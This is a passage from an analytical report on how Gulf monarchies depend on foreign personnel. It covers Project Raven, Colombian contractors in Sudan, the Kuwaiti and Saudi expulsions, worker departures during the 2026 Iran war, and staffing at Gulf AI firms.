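Other governments have copied the idea of controlling what former staff do. Since 2024 Australia has required many former defence personnel to get permission before working for a foreign military or government. It exempts a few close allies, but not the UAE. The rule came too late to affect Mike Hindmarsh's years in command of the UAE's Presidential Guard, but the next Australian general may need permission to take such a post.

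The high approval rates may mean that American and Gulf interests usually coincide, rather than that these rules are weak. The UAE could hardly have kept hundreds of Westerners in its forces if their governments had objected. The rules matter more when someone's work is directed against his own country, as happened in an Emirati surveillance programme called Project Raven.

### Project Raven

Project Raven is the closest Gulf precedent for a ruler who depends on foreign technical staff. It employed more than a dozen former American intelligence workers to help the UAE spy on governments, suspected militants and critics of the monarchy. Most public information about it comes from Christopher Bing and Joel Schectman's reporting for Reuters, which began in January 2019, and from a US criminal case in 2021.

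Starting in 2008, a consulting firm run by Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism adviser, helped the UAE set up an early version of this kind of unit. Clarke told Reuters that its purpose was to fight terrorism. The work later passed to CyberPoint, a Maryland company.

Lori Stroud joined in 2014, after about ten years working for the US National Security Agency (NSA), first in the military and then as a contractor. In 2013 she had recommended bringing another contractor, Edward Snowden, onto her team, shortly before he leaked many of the agency's secrets. Stroud told Reuters that this ruined her team's reputation. Marc Baier, a former NSA colleague, then offered her a job in Abu Dhabi that paid more than $200,000 a year. The offer was more attractive because her prospects at home had worsened.

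The team worked in a converted mansion that staff called the Villa. Stroud said that on her first day, managers gave her a cover story about defending the UAE from attacks, then told her that the unit really worked for the UAE's equivalent of the NSA and would never be publicly acknowledged. The Americans did much of the technical work, but an Emirati usually gave the final command for an operation. Former staff said this was meant to protect the Americans legally.

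CyberPoint also had a US licence for its work, which set limits that included a ban on targeting Americans. Staff could cite these limits when their Emirati employers wanted work that the licence didn't allow. The company denied wrongdoing, and its founder said it had worked on defence.

In late 2015 the Emiratis moved the project from CyberPoint to DarkMatter, a company in Abu Dhabi. Former staff told Reuters that officials had become uncomfortable with foreigners controlling a core part of their national security. The Americans could join DarkMatter or go home.

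At least eight left. Some were uneasy because managers gave vague answers when they asked whether the project would target Americans. Others accepted, including Baier and Stroud. The UAE replaced the foreign company but kept many of the foreigners because it still needed them. Since those most likely to object had left, the remaining team was probably more compliant for a while.

Stroud had known for some time that the unit spied on activists and journalists, and she had helped it do so. She told Reuters that the UAE had its own intelligence aims and that she could accept some targets she found uncomfortable. But she wouldn't accept spying on Americans.

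According to her account, she found an American's passport details in the system in the spring of 2017. Supervisors told her that the collection was a mistake. As a lead analyst, she could still see a list of requested targets that was normally open only to Emirati staff. She checked it and found more Americans, including journalists. When she kept asking questions, her managers put her on leave, took her passport and phones, and had her escorted out of the building. They let her go home about two months later.

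FBI agents had approached her at an airport the year before, and she had refused to help them. After returning to the United States, she contacted them. In 2019 she spoke publicly to Reuters.

Gargash responded that the UAE had a "cyber capability" because it had to protect itself, but denied that it targeted American citizens or friendly countries. The dispute over particular targets is hard for outsiders to settle because much of the evidence comes from former employees, who had reasons to present their own conduct favourably. But Reuters also spoke to former staff other than Stroud and reviewed internal documents, and US prosecutors later set out much of what the managers had done.

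In September 2021 Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, former senior managers at the Emirati company, reached an agreement with the US Department of Justice, which had charged them with conspiring to break export-control and computer-crime laws. Despite warnings, they had kept providing services that needed a US licence after leaving the company that held one. The three men agreed to pay $1.685 million in total, cooperate with the FBI, give up any security clearance for life and accept limits on their future work. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men complied.

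| Manager | Payment agreed in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Marc Baier | $750,000 |
| Ryan Adams | $600,000 |
| Daniel Gericke | $335,000 |

None of them went to prison. Reuters reported that some of the project's managers earned more than $400,000 a year, and at that salary even Baier's payment would be less than two years' pay. Someone offered such a job might still think it worthwhile. But losing a security clearance for life rules out much of the best-paid intelligence work in America, and later recruits couldn't count on avoiding prison.

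Congress then restricted this career path. Since 2022, people leaving certain US intelligence jobs have had to wait 30 months before doing security or intelligence work for a foreign government or a company it controls, unless they get a waiver. A later change made the ban permanent for a few adversaries, including China, Russia and Iran, but not for any Gulf monarchy. An analyst who leaves the NSA today can still work for the UAE eventually, though some of what she knows will be out of date by then.

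For years the UAE got the work it paid for. Nobody on the team is known to have sabotaged the UAE's systems or tried to bring down its government. Most of the Americans either did the work or quietly left, as the theory of the removable foreigner would predict. The arrangement failed after the UAE began targeting other Americans, when a single analyst was enough to expose it.

### Colombians in Sudan

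Colombia has less power than the United States to punish its citizens for foreign service, but Colombians who have fought abroad for Emirati companies have also exposed secrets. In May 2026, Human Rights Watch's *From Bogotá to El Fasher* presented evidence that an Abu Dhabi company, Global Security Services Group (GSSG), had apparently hired Colombian contractors to fight in Sudan. The contractors supported the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army. At least 300 had gone to Sudan by September 2025.

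Human Rights Watch interviewed two of these men by video or phone after they had returned. The first said A4SI, a Colombian agency, had offered him a year of guarding oil facilities for $3,400 and had not mentioned Sudan. He flew to Dubai in September 2024, waited in an Abu Dhabi hotel for a week and then took a charter flight to Libya with about 160 other Colombians. From there, the route led overland to Darfur, in western Sudan.

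The second man knew he was going to a war. In March 2025 he travelled to Somalia, spent about ten days in an underground bunker and flew to Abu Dhabi, where nobody stamped his passport. He said he then trained for about 20 days at a military base in Ghiyathi, a town in the emirate, before flying through Chad to Sudan. There he trained RSF recruits, many of whom he described as "young children".

Documents support parts of these accounts. A confidentiality agreement from August 2024 barred one contractor from commenting publicly or privately and warned of liability under the UAE's civil and criminal law. He was not one of the two men interviewed, but another contractor told the Colombian news site La Silla Vacía that he had also signed a confidentiality clause. Such threats worry a retired soldier in Colombia, especially one who feels that recruiters deceived him, much less than they would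 worry someone living in Abu Dhabi.

The men also unintentionally left evidence of where they had been. One posted a video of himself jogging around an apparent military facility near Abu Dhabi, and later posted another from the airport at Nyala, in Darfur. The second interviewee had a screenshot of his phone's location inside the Ghiyathi base. Researchers matched these images to satellite photographs. An employer that recruits hundreds of men with smartphones can't keep an operation secret through contracts alone.

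Witnesses also told Human Rights Watch that they had seen foreigners, who the organisation believes were Colombians, with the RSF when it captured El Fasher in October 2025 and carried out mass killings. Several said the foreigners stood and watched. The evidence does not identify any Emirati official who ordered the deployment, and Human Rights Watch says it is not claiming that the senior figures linked to GSSG knew of it. It argues that the state was involved because military sites were used, the company has close ties to the government, and such a tightly controlled state is unlikely to have missed what was happening on its own bases.

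The UAE denies supporting either side in Sudan's war. According to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, the UAE says any such operations would break Emirati law and have no state authorisation. Neither the government nor GSSG had answered Human Rights Watch's letters by 19 May 2026. Using a private company makes such denials easier, which may be part of why governments hire contractors.

Earlier recruits had also talked after they returned. In 2020 Human Rights Watch reported that another Emirati company had brought more than 200 Sudanese men to the same base at Ghiyathi and deceived them into working in Libya.

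The United States acted against the Colombian network before Colombia did much about it. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on A4SI and seven other people and companies in December 2025, and on five more in April 2026, including the agency that had replaced A4SI. Human Rights Watch was still urging Colombia to criminalize mercenary recruitment. A foreign contractor can therefore face pressure from a government that is neither his own nor his employer's, particularly if he is paid through the international banking system.

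### What deportation can't undo

Deportation works best against people who can do harm only while they are in the country. A striking labourer sent back to Kathmandu can no longer block a building site in Doha, and a dismissed soldier leaves without his rifle, but an analyst still knows about the government's targets after she goes home. Once Stroud was allowed to leave, the FBI and reporters could reach her. Sending the Dhofaris home would similarly have put trained men within reach of the rebels.

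A ruler could instead stop people leaving. The UAE kept Stroud's passport for a while, and Kuwait's exit permits let employers legally delay a departure. But a home government may not accept this for long. In November 2018 an Emirati court sentenced Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student researching the country's security policy, to life in prison for spying, which he denied. After an outcry in Britain, the UAE pardoned him within a week and sent him home. He wasn't an employee, but his case could easily discourage an engineer considering a job in Abu Dhabi.

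An easier precaution is to hide from foreign staff what a system does, but this gets harder the more a government relies on them to keep it working. Project Raven's Emirati managers allowed only their own nationals to see the list of requested targets. Stroud could see it anyway because her job as lead analyst required wide access.

A host government also can't easily overcome the home government's power over foreign personnel by paying them more. The UAE could pay Baier's team far more than an American agency would, but it couldn't give them immunity from American courts. It could have offered them citizenship so that they never needed to go home. They would then have had less reason to fear the American government, but the UAE would have had a harder time getting rid of them.

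## What happens when foreign personnel leave or are expelled?

Project Raven kept running after at least eight of its Americans left. Gulf states have also lost tens of thousands of foreigners at once, which is harder to manage. In some cases, a government decided that most people of one nationality had to leave. In others, people left because they were in danger or had lost their jobs, often when the government wanted them to stay.

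A government can replace foreign workers more easily after expelling them than after a war frightens them into leaving. Plenty of people in other countries still want the vacant jobs after an expulsion, but a war also discourages potential replacements.

### Kuwait's Palestinians, 1990–91

When Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, about 400,000 Palestinians lived there, nearly a fifth of the population. Many families had arrived in the 1950s and 1960s, when Kuwait was setting up its schools and ministries. Palestinians worked as teachers, doctors, engineers, civil servants and bank staff as well as labourers.

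About half of Kuwait's Palestinians had already left by the country's liberation in 1991, before the expulsions Davidson refers to. Some were abroad on summer holiday when the Iraqis invaded and never came back. Others left because they had lost their jobs and savings and the country had become dangerous. People of every nationality left for similar reasons. India flew home about 170,000 of its citizens, and several hundred thousand Kuwaitis also fled, so being a citizen didn't ensure that someone would stay.

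Perhaps 150,000 to 180,000 Palestinians were still in Kuwait when a US-led coalition drove out the Iraqi army in late February 1991. Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, had leaned towards Iraq, and many Kuwaitis treated Palestinians as collaborators, although some Palestinians had helped Kuwaitis during the occupation. Middle East Watch, now part of Human Rights Watch, documented killings, torture and forced deportations in the following months.

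Most of the Palestinians who left Kuwait after the liberation probably went without a deportation order. The government refused to rehire them or renew their permits, and it kept out many who had been abroad. By 1992 only a few tens of thousands remained. Around 300,000 people from Kuwait and other Gulf states had moved to Jordan, because most Palestinians in Kuwait held Jordanian passports. Palestinians from Gaza who had only Egyptian travel documents found it much harder to get into another country.

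Egyptians, whose country had sent troops to the coalition, took many of the teaching and professional jobs that Palestinians had left. Kuwaitis filled some of the others, and Asian workers became more common in the rest of the economy. Historians know more about how many Palestinians left than about how long particular posts stayed empty.

The war also makes it hard to tell how much damage the expulsions did. Iraqi troops had set fire to more than 600 oil wells and wrecked power and water plants, which would have stopped much of the economy anyway. With so many families gone, the schools needed fewer teachers. Kuwait also used its large investments abroad to pay American engineers to restore emergency power and foreign companies to put out the oil fires, most of which were out by November 1991.

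Kuwaiti officials had said they wanted citizens to be a majority after the war, but the country replaced one group of foreigners mostly with others. In the 1995 census, citizens were about 42 percent of the population, a larger share than before the invasion.

### Yemenis in Saudi Arabia, 1990

Saudi Arabia forced out even more people in 1990, largely by changing one rule. Until then, Yemenis could live and run businesses in the kingdom without a Saudi sponsor. In September, after Yemen declined to back action against Iraq, the government ended this exemption and gave them about two months to find a sponsor. Around 800,000 left, though estimates range from 700,000 to a million. Many had to sell their shops and belongings quickly and cheaply.

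Yemen's population grew by more than 5 percent within months, and the country lost much of the money its workers had been sending home. Saudi employers had an easier time because Yemenis worked mainly in construction, transport and small shops, and Egyptians and Asians could take over most of these jobs without long training. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a Gulf state expelled its engineers.

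The expulsion didn't end Saudi Arabia's use of Yemeni labour. By 2013 enough Yemenis were in the kingdom for the government to start removing them again, at about 2,000 a day according to Davidson. Yemen expected 210,000 to return.

### The Saudi removals of 2013

This time the government was trying to free up jobs for citizens. It warned employers to meet their Nitaqat quotas of Saudi staff and threatened foreigners without valid papers with jail and deportation. It first set the deadline for July 2013, then moved it to 4 November.

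Davidson counts over a million deportations in about a year, from a foreign population he puts at eight million in early 2013. The interior ministry confirmed a quarter of a million in three months, or about 2,700 a day. Before the final deadline, the Indian embassy had also issued more than 90,000 emergency exit visas, Pakistan had repatriated 50,000 people, and up to 300,000 Egyptians had reportedly gone home over the summer.

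After the November deadline, foreigners in several cities fought the security forces and the armed and unarmed citizens who had joined the round-ups. Many of these foreigners had reportedly lived in the kingdom for years. Removing a whole neighbourhood takes police, detention space and transport as well as a signed order.

Saudis mostly didn't take the vacated jobs, especially the manual ones. Large investment firms said that companies had cancelled or delayed almost $27 billion of construction, transport and retail projects. That total includes projects that were only delayed, and investors had an interest in making the policy look expensive, so the figure is better evidence of disruption than of its cost. Peck's estimate that 11,000 companies closed covers the earlier phase of the quotas, so it can't be added to the $27 billion.

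Kuwait announced a similar plan in 2013, to cut its foreign population by 100,000 a year for ten years. It reportedly deported 12,000 people in a year for traffic violations alone. It also ended the contracts of several hundred foreign teachers when they turned 60, although it had recently raised the public-sector retirement age to 65. But noncitizens still made up 67.9 percent of the population at the end of 2024, down from nearly 70 percent in early 2013. The government could easily remove individuals, but employers in Kuwait kept hiring more foreigners.

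The Kuwaiti and Saudi governments both removed large numbers of people and stayed in power, but neither reduced its dependence on foreigners for long. Only Kuwait removed a large class of professionals, who were Palestinian. Half of them had already fled by then, and the government could use oil money to buy emergency help.

### Six months of war, then more

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran responded by striking the Gulf states. A ceasefire followed in April and an interim peace deal in June. The truce broke down in July, when regular barrages of missiles and drones hit Kuwait and Bahrain. At the end of October people in the region still feared a new round of fighting.

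The UAE took the heaviest fire early in the war. By 19 March, attacks had killed eight people there and wounded 157, according to bne IntelliNews' *Dubai faces expat exodus as war shatters safe-haven reputation* (2026). Around the start of April, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Migrant workers keep Dubai running but can’t afford to flee Iranian strikes* reported that more than a dozen civilians had been killed across the Gulf, most of them migrant workers. One was Muzaffar Ali Ghulam, a 27-year-old Pakistani driver killed by shrapnel in Dubai on 7 March. By late August the death toll in the Gulf had reached 41, according to *'No other option'* (2026), an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report published in the Oman Observer.

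India's figures, which cover the wider region, show that most of the Indians killed in the conflict were seafarers. At the end of July the toll was 16 dead and 75 injured, according to Hindustan Times' *16 Indians killed, 75 more injured in West Asia conflict since Feb* (2026). *16 Indians Killed in West Asia Conflict* (2026), by the news agency ANI, adds that ten of the dead were seafarers and that the deaths occurred in or around Oman, the UAE, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq. By 28 October the death toll was 22, including 14 seafarers, according to The New Indian Express' *22 Indians, including 14 seafarers, killed in West Asia conflict, says MEA* (2026).

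About 18,000 Indian seafarers work on commercial ships in the region, so 14 deaths is roughly one in 1,300. The other eight deaths were among about ten million Indians living in the Gulf monarchies, or less than one in a million. The comparison is rough because crews rotate and the figures cover slightly different areas, but the risk at sea was clearly hundreds of times higher. For most people on land, the war was frightening and expensive but unlikely to kill them. Whether they stayed is therefore only weak evidence of how foreigners would behave in a war like Kuwait's in 1990.

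### Was there an exodus?

In March, bne IntelliNews called the departures from Dubai the largest outflow of foreign residents in decades. Goldman Sachs, Citi and Standard Chartered were among the firms that told staff to work from home or relocate, and a tower that houses several big banks stood largely empty. But the article gave no count of departures. It cited a 12 percent expatriate unemployment rate as a sign of the damage, but that figure was for February, and the war began on the last day of that month.

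Indian government figures from April seemed to show a much larger exodus, but they counted passengers arriving from West Asia, not workers who had given up their jobs. The count, which Asia News Network's *Over 1 million Indians have returned from West Asia since February 28* (2026) relied on, had reached 1.319 million by 27 April, according to Asianet Newsable's *MEA* (2026). It could include tourists, business travellers and people going home for a wedding, and the government did not subtract those who flew back.

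The total is also less remarkable than it looks, at about 22,700 arrivals a day from the whole of West Asia. In 2024 Dubai's main airport alone handled about 12 million passengers travelling to and from India, or around 16,000 a day towards India. Arrivals from the whole region may well have been lower than in an ordinary spring, because airlines had cancelled so many flights.

Siddiqui found no mass exodus as of April and accused Western writers of exaggerating. His ten middle-class interviewees, mostly in the UAE, can't establish by themselves that there was no exodus, and they probably didn't include people who had already left for good. He also drew on press reports, but his brief predates the July attacks on Kuwait and Bahrain.

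The best numbers are for Dubai, from The National's *Dubai population rebounds after dropping by 61,000 at height of Iran war* (2026). The figure below for the eve of the war is the March total plus those 61,000 people.

| Date | Population of Dubai |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 4.58 million |
| Eve of the war | about 4.71 million |
| End of March 2026 | 4.65 million |
| End of June 2026 | 4.74 million |

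Dubai's population fell by 1.3 percent in March and had recovered by the end of June. Officials emphasised that the city had 157,000 more residents than at the start of the year, but it had gained about 130,000 of them before the war began and only about 30,000 between then and the end of June. At its usual growth of 6 to 7 percent a year, Dubai would have gained about 100,000 in those four months. The war therefore seems to have left the city with around 70,000 fewer residents than it would otherwise have had, because some people left and others never came.

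Net figures can hide a lot of movement. The New Arab's *One in eight Britons left UAE amid Iran war* (2026) cites official estimates, obtained by the Financial Times, that about 30,000 British residents were outside the UAE in early April, or 10 to 15 percent of the long-term British population. That is equal to half of Dubai's net loss in March, although the estimate covers the whole country. The National (2026) noted that some of these Britons had only gone away for the Eid holiday. Dubai's count relies partly on administrative records, so it may include a banker who is working from London but still has a valid permit. Finance Middle East noted that the count also doesn't separate foreigners from citizens.

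Many of those who left soon came back. In June, *Being home feels like a big exhale* (Husain, Palat and Gajitos, 2026) described families returning to the UAE after the interim peace deal. In August, Oman Observer reported that most foreign workers in the Gulf had stayed, even after the attacks resumed. Many people, especially wealthier ones, did leave, as the March reports said, but Dubai was not emptying. The employment figures run only to the summer, so the number of people who left in the autumn is still unknown as of early December 2026.

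### Jobs, pay and recruitment

Foreigners who stayed often earned less, though the evidence is patchy and much of it comes from a few sectors. *Saudi's expat workforce shrinks for the first time* (Martin, 2026) uses official employment figures, while *The Fire Reaches India* (Ullekh, 2026) collects accounts from Indians across the region. *Flight or plight* (Balaba, 2026) reports on Filipinos going to work in the Middle East, and The National (2026) covered a survey of businesses in the UAE.

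| Place | Period in 2026 | What changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubai | March to August | Layoffs and pay cuts in services and tourism | Oman Observer |
| Saudi Arabia | April to June | 16,000 fewer foreign workers, mainly in construction | Martin |
| UAE | July | Employment rose in the private sector outside oil | The National |
| Kuwait | By October | Pay cuts and job losses in areas such as marketing | Ullekh |
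| Philippines to the Middle East | Six months | 35% fewer workers sent, and up to 64% fewer early in the war | Balaba |

Dubai's tourism industry suffered most visibly. Passenger numbers at its airports fell by 66 percent in March, and hotels closed, according to Middle East Eye. Some bars and restaurants cut staff as soon as the first drones hit. A clerk in Dubai who had been hoping to stay another ten years told Ullekh that he was working fewer hours and earning 30 percent less than before the war.

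The Saudi decline was the first in more than two years, but 16,000 is a tiny part of a foreign workforce of many millions, and layoffs unrelated to the war may have contributed.

The fall in recruitment could matter more over time than the departures. Suppose an employer has 1,000 workers on two-year contracts and nobody renews, so about 250 finish every six months. If recruitment drops by 35 percent, only about 163 new people arrive in that time, and the workforce shrinks by 87 even if nobody leaves early. MEED's *Iran conflict curbs migrant labour flows to Gulf* (2026) also reported a sharp fall in workers leaving the main sending countries. In 1990 Saudi employers could replace Yemenis with people from further away, but in 2026 people further away could watch the attacks on their phones, which may have deterred them from coming. Some of the fall may instead have come from employers who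 had stopped hiring.

### Expulsions in the middle of the war

While workers worried about whether to stay, the UAE was deporting some of them. *Pakistani workers say their faith cost them their jobs in the UAE* (Hadid, 2026) reports that, according to Pakistani Shia, the government began deporting them soon after the war started. Officials may have suspected them because Iran is mainly Shia, but the deportees' accounts don't show how officials chose whom to deport. Pakistan's National Assembly also heard in June that the UAE had deported about 3,500 Pakistanis for breaking its social media rules during the war (*3,500 Pakistanis deported from UAE over social media law violations*, Dunya News, 2026).

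The threat of punishment reached many more people. Human Rights Watch's *Gulf States* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International, described police checking workers' phones at random for pictures of attacks. A restaurant worker in Kuwait who earned 150 dinars a month said the fine could be as high as 1,000 dinars, more than half a year's pay for him.

The threat of deportation clearly still worked against ordinary workers, even under bombardment. It also makes public statements of loyalty harder to believe. Several of Siddiqui's interviewees said they trusted the government to protect them and considered the Gulf home. Many surely meant it, particularly those who had grown up there, but a noncitizen who felt otherwise had good reason not to say so.

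### Who could leave?

Money made a large difference to who could leave. In the first days of the war, private jets out of Dubai cost up to $250,000, while Jibril Mukalaz, a Ugandan cleaner at the city's fish market, was earning about $270 a month. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he was very scared and had no choice but to stay. His two-year contract included one ticket home, at the end. A $400 flight would take more than seven months of the money he normally sends to his family. Ghulam's cousin Masood couldn't leave either, because he was still paying off a debt in Pakistan.

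Other low earners could have afforded the fare but had nothing to go back to. Frank Ankomah, an electrician from Ghana, sends home about half of the $500 he earns each month. He said his family would have no money whether he died or went home. A Syrian woman in Dubai told AFP that she stayed, despite a pay cut, because she had no other option. Darly Lanzuela, who works in a shopping centre, earns ten times what she would in the Philippines. The exit condition from the guard example fits these people well, except that it leaves out the cost of the journey.

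Employers could still send such workers away when hotels were empty, even if the workers had been unable to leave when they were frightened. In March, bne IntelliNews reported that low-paid Indians, Pakistanis and Bangladeshis were going home or onto forced leave with no guarantee of return.

Nationality mattered as well as pay. The United States arranged evacuation flights for its citizens, but India, which has far more people in the Gulf, did not. One of Siddiqui's contacts said that Indians with the right connections could get help from diplomats, but had to pay the whole cost themselves. Americans and Britons could return to rich countries with plenty of jobs, and a businessman in Kuwait told Ullekh that many of his American and British partners had gone home for the time being.

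Skilled people from poorer countries are in between. Guevarra, the Filipino doctor in Dubai, would lose most of her income by going home, but she could apply to hospitals in Britain or Canada, an option a cleaner doesn't have. Siddiqui writes that emigration from the Gulf is strongest among highly skilled workers, and that many noncitizens study and start their careers there, then leave for a Western country where they can become citizens. Turkey and Britain hoped to attract people from the Gulf during the war.

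Low earners therefore stayed largely because they lacked alternatives, so their staying is little evidence of loyalty to the rulers. The most skilled workers, particularly those with strong passports, have the best alternatives and are also the hardest to replace. Even if they don't flee in the first week, they can still be a problem for a government, since many can take jobs elsewhere when their contracts end.

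### Engineers, plant operators and ships' crews

Bankers left quickly partly because they could work from another city. Power plant operators can't, so the bankers' departures are weak evidence of what the operators did. No published figures show how many of the Gulf's foreign engineers or utility operators left during the war.

The evidence on engineers consists of individual stories. Amro Hussein, an Egyptian who had lived in Kuwait for 12 years, fled by road with his wife and two daughters after a drone crashed into a nearby building. They came back four months later and decided to stay even if the attacks continued. Noovo Info's *«Pas d'autre choix»* (2026), a French version of the AFP report, identifies him as an engineer. A second Egyptian engineer in Kuwait was sending his wife and daughter home while he kept working. AFP didn't report what kind of engineering either man does, so they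 may not work on essential services. Still, if a utility's engineer had left for four months as Hussein did, it would have had to run without him at the most dangerous time.

In July the attacks damaged desalination and power plants in Kuwait, and the authorities asked residents to ration energy. A state most needs its operators and repair crews at such times. None of the reports cites a lack of staff as a cause of the rationing, which is a weak sign that enough people turned up for work. But Kuwaiti citizens hold many jobs in the state-run power sector, so we can't judge how reliable the foreign workers were from the plants' survival.

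There is more evidence about ships' crews, and it is worse for employers. In *The Gulf Is Losing Its Workforce*, Kumar (2026) describes messages that Indian seafarers sent their union, many asking for evacuation, after attacks on three ships in June killed four of their colleagues. Kumar also reports that some crew members gave up their final wages to get home, and that families were stopping their sons from taking jobs on tankers bound for the region.

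Kumar relies heavily on the union, which was demanding $5 million in compensation at the time, and he has no count of how many people quit. He cites a record 6,223 seafarers abandoned by shipping companies, but that was a worldwide figure for 2025, before the war. Official figures give his argument some support. India had repatriated 4,052 seafarers by August, according to Free Press Journal's *4,052 Indian Seafarers Repatriated From Gulf Region Amid Middle East Conflict* (2026). That is more than a fifth of the 18,000, though some of those repatriated had probably just finished their contracts. About 20,000 seafarers of all nationalities couldn't get out in June because the Strait of Hormuz was still largely closed.

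Seafarers can leave more easily than foreign staff on land. Many work under union agreements that let them refuse to sail into a war zone and go home at the employer's expense. Most don't live in the Gulf or depend on a Gulf residence permit. They also faced far more danger. A power plant operator who faced the same risk of dying and had a paid ticket home might well leave too.

The closest thing to an account of the oil industry's own maintenance comes from an employee of an Abu Dhabi company that supports major oil producers. He told Ullekh in October that the company had struggled to manage its seagoing crew since the war began. The crew worried mainly about safety, and managers had to make many compromises to get work done. Maintenance suffered, while wages and running costs rose. He is one anonymous source, but the problem he describes is milder than mass flight and probably more common.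 The crew gained bargaining power without leaving, because dismissal is little threat to people who already want to go home.

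## Are Gulf states using AI to need fewer foreigners, and who runs it?

The 2026 war made some foreign staff harder to recruit and more expensive to keep, which gives Gulf governments another reason to replace people with machines. Sami Mahroum made the case for automation in 2019 in *How an AI utopia would work*, an essay the World Economic Forum published. He argued that the Gulf states had few citizens compared with foreign workers and that the desert couldn't support further population growth, so automation appealed to them at a time when much of Europe feared it.

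Mahroum also expected automation to cause less political trouble in the Gulf than in Europe. European states depend on people earning wages and paying taxes, and automation threatens both. A Gulf state could own the machines and share out what they produce, as it already does with oil income. He imagined a UAE in 2071 where government machines make most necessities and people spend their time on leisure and culture. That would be a rentier state with far fewer foreigners. But Mahroum didn't discuss who would design and repair the machines.

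### What governments have announced

The UAE has made the most ambitious promise. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that 50 percent of government sectors, services and operations would use agentic AI within two years, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. Agentic AI is software that carries out a task from start to finish with little human involvement, such as checking a permit application and issuing the permit. *UAE to shift 50% of government services to AI within two years* (2026), from the Indian public broadcaster's News On AIR, reports that the government will assess federal bodies on how quickly they adopt agentic AI.

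The emirate of Abu Dhabi already aimed to have a fully AI-enabled government by 2027 (Emirates Insight, 2026). In January 2025 it budgeted 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) for the plan and predicted that it would create more than 5,000 jobs. This prediction is odd for a policy meant to save labour, but it makes sense if the government also wants the plan to employ citizens.

In May 2026 the federal cabinet chose the first services to move to AI agents, including services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. It also approved training for 80,000 federal employees, according to the Dubai Media Office. The government set no target for cutting staff alongside this. The programme is supposed to reduce operating costs, according to Ideas Anvil's *UAE Agentic AI plan*, so departments may shrink, but officials have promised retraining rather than redundancies.

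No Gulf government has published a count of foreign jobs that AI has replaced. Noncitizen employment across the region kept growing up to 2025, while chatbots and other generative AI were spreading. Saudi Arabia's foreign workforce fell in the spring of 2026, but the fall was mainly in construction and came during a war, so AI is unlikely to be the cause.

### Whose jobs would AI take?

The UAE's plan is aimed at the wrong jobs if the goal is to need fewer foreigners. Citizens mostly do administrative work, which is also the work AI agents are best suited to. Software that processes permits would therefore largely threaten the government jobs that the ruler gives citizens in return for their support. In Kuwait, where most working citizens have state jobs, automating government offices without finding other work for their staff would take away one of the main benefits of citizenship.

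Some foreigners would lose work too. Many companies employ a foreign clerk to handle government paperwork, and an AI agent at the ministry could leave him with little to do. But most foreigners in the Gulf build, clean, cook, drive or stand guard. Replacing them would take cheap, reliable robots, which is a different programme from putting AI agents in ministries.

Police and border officials have used automation for longer. In 2017, Dubai opened police stations with no officers at the counter, and travellers at its main airport can pass through passport control using facial recognition. Neither the police nor the immigration authority has published the number of posts this has saved.

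A change in the kind of people the police need may matter more than a change in the number. Presight, a data analytics company in Abu Dhabi, offers governments real-time data processing and predictive modelling for urban safety. Only 10.81 percent of its staff were Emirati at the end of 2025. If a police force hires fewer foreign constables and buys more of this kind of software, it still depends on foreigners, and some of them may get access to far more sensitive information than a constable learns on his street. An engineer who maintains a city's surveillance system, for example, may be able to search the records of everyone in it. Project Raven's managers had already found it hard to hide a system's targets from the foreigners who ran it.

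### The companies and their staff

Presight belongs to G42, the UAE's leading AI company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs G42. Sultan Al Jaber, who also runs ADNOC, chairs Presight. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was born in China, became a US citizen and later gave that up for Emirati citizenship, the New York Times reported in 2023. Naturalizing this foreign specialist makes him less likely to leave but harder to remove.

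Members of the ruling family and trusted citizens therefore run the industry, much as they run the oil companies and the army. The share of foreigners among the staff below them is much higher than at ADNOC, at least at the companies that publish figures. G42's *Reinventing Human Capital for an AI-Native Enterprise* counts more than 25,000 employees across the group, and G42 advertises more than 75 nationalities, but neither source gives the number of Emiratis. Figures are available for two listed companies in the group. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, reports Presight's total headcount, and *Space42 achieves Emiratisation rate of 37.54%* (Reddy, 2026) covers G42's satellite company. Microsoft (2025) describes its own UAE staff.

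| Employer in the UAE | Staff | Nationality | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42, all companies | over 25,000 (2024) | more than 75 nationalities | G42; G42 |
| Presight | more than 800, largely technical | 10.81% Emirati (end of 2025) | EnterpriseAM; Presight |
| Space42 | more than 620 (2025) | 37.54% Emirati, 58 nationalities | Reddy |
| Microsoft | almost 1,000, including nearly 100 engineers (2025) | 40 nationalities | Microsoft |

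Presight's figures imply that it has fewer than 100 Emiratis and more than 700 foreigners. ADNOC was 62.8 percent Emirati in 2025. Oil companies have had decades to train citizens, while Presight has more than tripled its staff since it went public in 2023. Space42's higher share of Emiratis may partly reflect its merger with an older state satellite operator.

Saudi Arabia's equivalent of G42 is Humain, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched in May 2025 under the country's sovereign wealth fund. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, is a Jordanian-American who previously led Aramco's technology arm (Martin, *The 'Switzerland' of AI*, 2026). Humain aims to have 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030 (Arab News, *From launch to IPO*, 2026), about 1.4 times the output of one of Barakah's nuclear reactors. In November 2025 it announced a deal with Nvidia and Amazon for 150,000 chips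 and another to build a 500-megawatt data centre for Elon Musk's xAI (Fortune, 2025).

Humain may have to scale these plans back. *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) reports that it is preparing to sell shares while the kingdom reins in spending. Its new investment fund will back companies that either use Saudi data centres or bring employees to the country, according to Semafor's *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year*, so Saudi Arabia is in effect paying to bring in more foreign specialists.

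Universities have also recruited abroad. Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence hired its president, Eric Xing, from Carnegie Mellon University. In 2021 Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah University of Science and Technology hired the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber to lead its AI research. These universities could eventually train enough citizens to replace some of the foreigners, as Aramco's training centres did, but for now they need foreigners to do the training.

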